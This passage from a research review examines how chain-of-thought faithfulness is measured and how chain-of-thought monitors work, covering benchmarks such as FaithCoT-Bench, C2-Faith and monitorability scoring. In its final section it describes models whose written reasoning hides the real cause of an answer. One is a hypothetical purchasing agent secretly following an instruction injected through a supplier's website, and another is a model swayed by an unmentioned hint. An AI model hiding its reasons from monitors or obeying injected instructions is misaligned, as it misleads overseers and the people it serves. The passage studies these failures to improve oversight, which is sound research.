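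That agreement is high partly because the experts had already settled or discarded the hard cases. They also read only the question, the chain and the answer, looking for reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already chosen and reasoning with gaps or contradictions. In one chain, the model considers whether "coma" originally stood for "Cessation Of Motor Activity", explains that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and correctly concludes that it was never an acronym. The experts marked this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. It is hard to find any reversal in the text, and reading it can't show whether the model relied on the Greek origin.

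Shen and colleagues then used the labels to grade eleven automatic detectors. The table gives F1 scores for some of them, first on chains from Llama 3.1 8B and then on chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Detector | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 / 25.0 | 42.7 / 34.8 | 37.4 / 13.6 | 43.8 / 20.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 47.9 / 37.5 | 60.7 / 38.5 | 66.7 / 40.0 | 51.6 / 44.4 |
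| Early answering | 48.6 / 43.8 | 52.6 / 46.2 | 53.3 / 30.3 | 48.3 / 63.2 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 77.7 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 50.9 | 67.8 / 41.6 | 79.2 / 42.5 |

The paper concludes that model judges are the best detectors. But the judge reads the same text as the experts, and its prompt describes the same two faults, so the judge and the experts would probably agree whether or not the labels were right. Researchers in the older literature would have used the interventions to check the readers' judgments.

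Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did test whether readers understand a model's reasoning. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning that two models wrote for simple maths problems, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and counted that sentence as dependent on the missing one if its meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. People can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong about the model, which a high κ would not reveal.

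The removal test is an imperfect standard, though. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed that sentence, so the "Hmm" sentence was the correct choice under the test. A reader might reasonably pick the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but removing that one made no difference, probably because the problem also gives the length.

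Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin without the crucial one. Seeing the result of this intervention hardly helped, because they still had to guess its cause. Judges in a hint test have an easier job because the researchers already know that the hint changed the answer. The judge only has to decide whether the chain credits the hint, which a reader can tell from the text, even if classifiers disagree about what counts as a mention. The old objection therefore still applies to the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, but is much weaker against judges in hint tests.

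### Does a wrong step make a chain unfaithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted tests of faithfulness to ignore whether the model was right. Mittal and Arike (2026) define faithfulness in *C2-Faith* by two properties of the written argument: each step follows from the ones before it, and no essential step is missing. They started with PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions whose steps people had marked as correct or incorrect, and kept 450 chains in which every step was correct. A language model then rewrote one step in each chain so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three other models judged single steps and then whole chains.

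| Judge | Altered steps caught (%) | Correct steps wrongly flagged (%) | Altered step located exactly in the chain (%) | Unaltered chains wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The judges usually detected an altered step when they had only that step to check. When they checked whole chains, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the chains that had none. The judge models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

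Better judges would not make *C2-Faith* a test of faithfulness in the older sense. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to describe the computation that produced the output, which *C2-Faith* never examines. If a model works out 7 × 8 as 54 and writes that down, its chain would fail even though it accurately reports the mistake. A model that copied its answer from a hint and then wrote a flawless derivation would pass. Mittal and Arike separate faithfulness from the correctness of the final answer, but not from the correctness of the steps. They acknowledge that *FaithCoT-Bench* uses a different notion, alignment with the model's internal computation.

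Shen and colleagues told their expert annotators that a chain containing errors can be faithful, but the annotators still marked 204 of 393 chains with wrong answers as unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of 790 chains with right answers (23%). Shen and colleagues call this association weak (a correlation of 0.286). Models may misreport their reasoning more often when they are wrong. But the faults the annotators looked for, such as skipped steps and irrelevant arguments, are also common ways to reach a wrong answer, so some of the association may come from the definition of unfaithfulness.

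*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a re-analysis of these labels, argues that metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where models are wrong. It also found that the documentation for a four-way code in the released data didn't match the data, so anyone who relied on the documentation would have swapped the groups being compared. The mismatch didn't affect the labels.

### Comparing chains of different lengths

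ERASER had every word-scoring method highlight the same number of words, since a longer rationale tends to look more comprehensive. Researchers rarely match the lengths of chains of thought, even though a longer chain has more room to mention a hint. Siegel and colleagues come closest to a control with F-AUROC, which combines a model's explanations at five requested levels of detail, but they applied it to explanations much shorter than the reasoning of current models.

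Chain length is hard to control because the chain is part of how the model reaches its answer. A researcher can trim a highlight from 80 words to 20 without affecting the classifier's prediction, which is already made, but asking a model to reason in a quarter of the space may change its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictory answers to pairs of related questions. It found that one version of a model declined to answer some questions because it lacked the information. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote a longer chain and invented reasons to answer yes or no.

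Long chains also distort the scores. Early answering, which cuts the chain after each sentence and checks whether the answer changes, is still one of the main metrics in *CASE* (2026). Suppose a model settles on its answer at sentence 20 and stops. Nearly every cut changes the answer, so the chain appears to matter a great deal. If the model instead checks its work for another 180 sentences, only about 10% of the cuts change the answer. The second chain scores far worse, although the model reached its answer in the same 20 sentences both times.

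*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) suggests that such tails exist. It measured how much a model's confidence changed when steps were wrong, on tasks including logic and arithmetic, and found a "reasoning horizon" after which steps contributed little to the prediction. An average over all steps therefore depends on how long the model continues past that point. Reporting scores by position in the chain would avoid some of this problem, but two models may still divide the same reasoning into different numbers of sentences.

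### Answers that vary between runs

The classifiers in ERASER gave the same probabilities each time they were run on the same text, but a language model's words are usually generated partly at random, so its answers can vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that this undermines the model assumption, which links identical predictions to identical reasoning, because even a single model may make different predictions on the same input.

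A weaker form of the assumption can hold if researchers compare how often each answer occurs, but noise is a more immediate problem. If a model labels a review "positive" on 70% of runs and "negative" on 30%, two runs on that review will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A researcher who runs the model once before inserting a word and once after will see the label change 42% of the time even if the word has no effect, and may then call the explanation unfaithful for not mentioning the word.

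The position paper adds that tiny edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer, and recommends measuring this sensitivity separately. Otherwise, a test may attribute a changed answer to the meaning of an inserted word when any edit to the text would have changed it.

One remedy is to have the model always pick the most probable next token, as Siegel and colleagues and Levy and colleagues did. This removes random differences between runs, but examines only one of the many chains that users might see. The alternative is to sample repeatedly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used 20 responses per question, then 100 for the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithfulness. On average, 76% of the contradictory pairs remained with the larger sample.

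*Thought Branches* argues that a single chain is never enough to interpret a reasoning model. Its resampling showed that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the models' final decisions, though someone reading only one chain might easily have taken such a sentence as the reason.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain can be useful for monitoring without being a complete account of the model's reasoning. Models that exploit flaws in their training or follow malicious instructions on a website often write that they are doing so, and a monitor that catches some of these cases is worth having even if it misses others.

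Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in its chain of thought. It may tend to think out loud, which training could change, or the task may be too hard to do any other way. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next token, so for longer sequences it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful act needs extended planning, some of that planning should therefore appear in the chain. Korbak and colleagues say that existing faithfulness tests do not separate these two reasons, and that most use only simple question answering.

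Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, stopped trying to measure faithfulness directly because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Five models averaged between 95% and 99.9% of the maximum score on hard questions.

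They depart from the older rules on purpose. They score only chains that led to correct answers, because a confused model writes poor reasoning and they did not want the score to reflect ability. They also don't penalise length, since a monitor can cope with extra text as long as the important reasoning is there. Leaving out wrong answers is a weakness in a safety measure, because an overseer also needs to understand a model when it goes wrong.

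The high coverage scores also need caution, because a score of 95% may not mean that almost nothing is missing. Mittal and Arike used the same 0–4 scale after deleting steps from the middle of their maths chains. With 10% of those steps gone, the average scores from their three judges were still 3.75 to 3.90, or 94% to 98% of the maximum. With 70% gone, the averages were still around 3, compared with 2.17 from a reference judge that had access to the missing steps. However, Emmons and colleagues used a different judge and prompt, and in their own checks the scores fell when they removed important reasoning.

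A rationale with perfect coverage could still hide a reason for the model's answer. A model swayed by a professor's opinion could write a clear, complete argument for the suggested answer without mentioning the professor, and score 4 out of 4 on both properties. Emmons and colleagues state that their scores do not measure faithfulness.

Accurate prediction has the same limit. Suppose a purchasing agent always chooses one supplier and explains that it has the lowest price, but is actually following an instruction hidden on the supplier's website. A monitor that reads the explanation predicts every purchase correctly, and nobody discovers the real reason until another supplier becomes cheaper and the agent doesn't switch. The argument that hard tasks force models to write down their reasoning hardly applies here, because following a simple instruction or preference takes little reasoning. *Chain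 of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that even on hard tasks a chain might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that explanations also be judged by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. It still requires faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A monitor that finds evidence of wrongdoing doesn't need a guarantee that the chain is faithful, because an incomplete chain can still contain a confession. When the monitor finds nothing, the overseer has to know how much the chain might have left out, which is a question about faithfulness.
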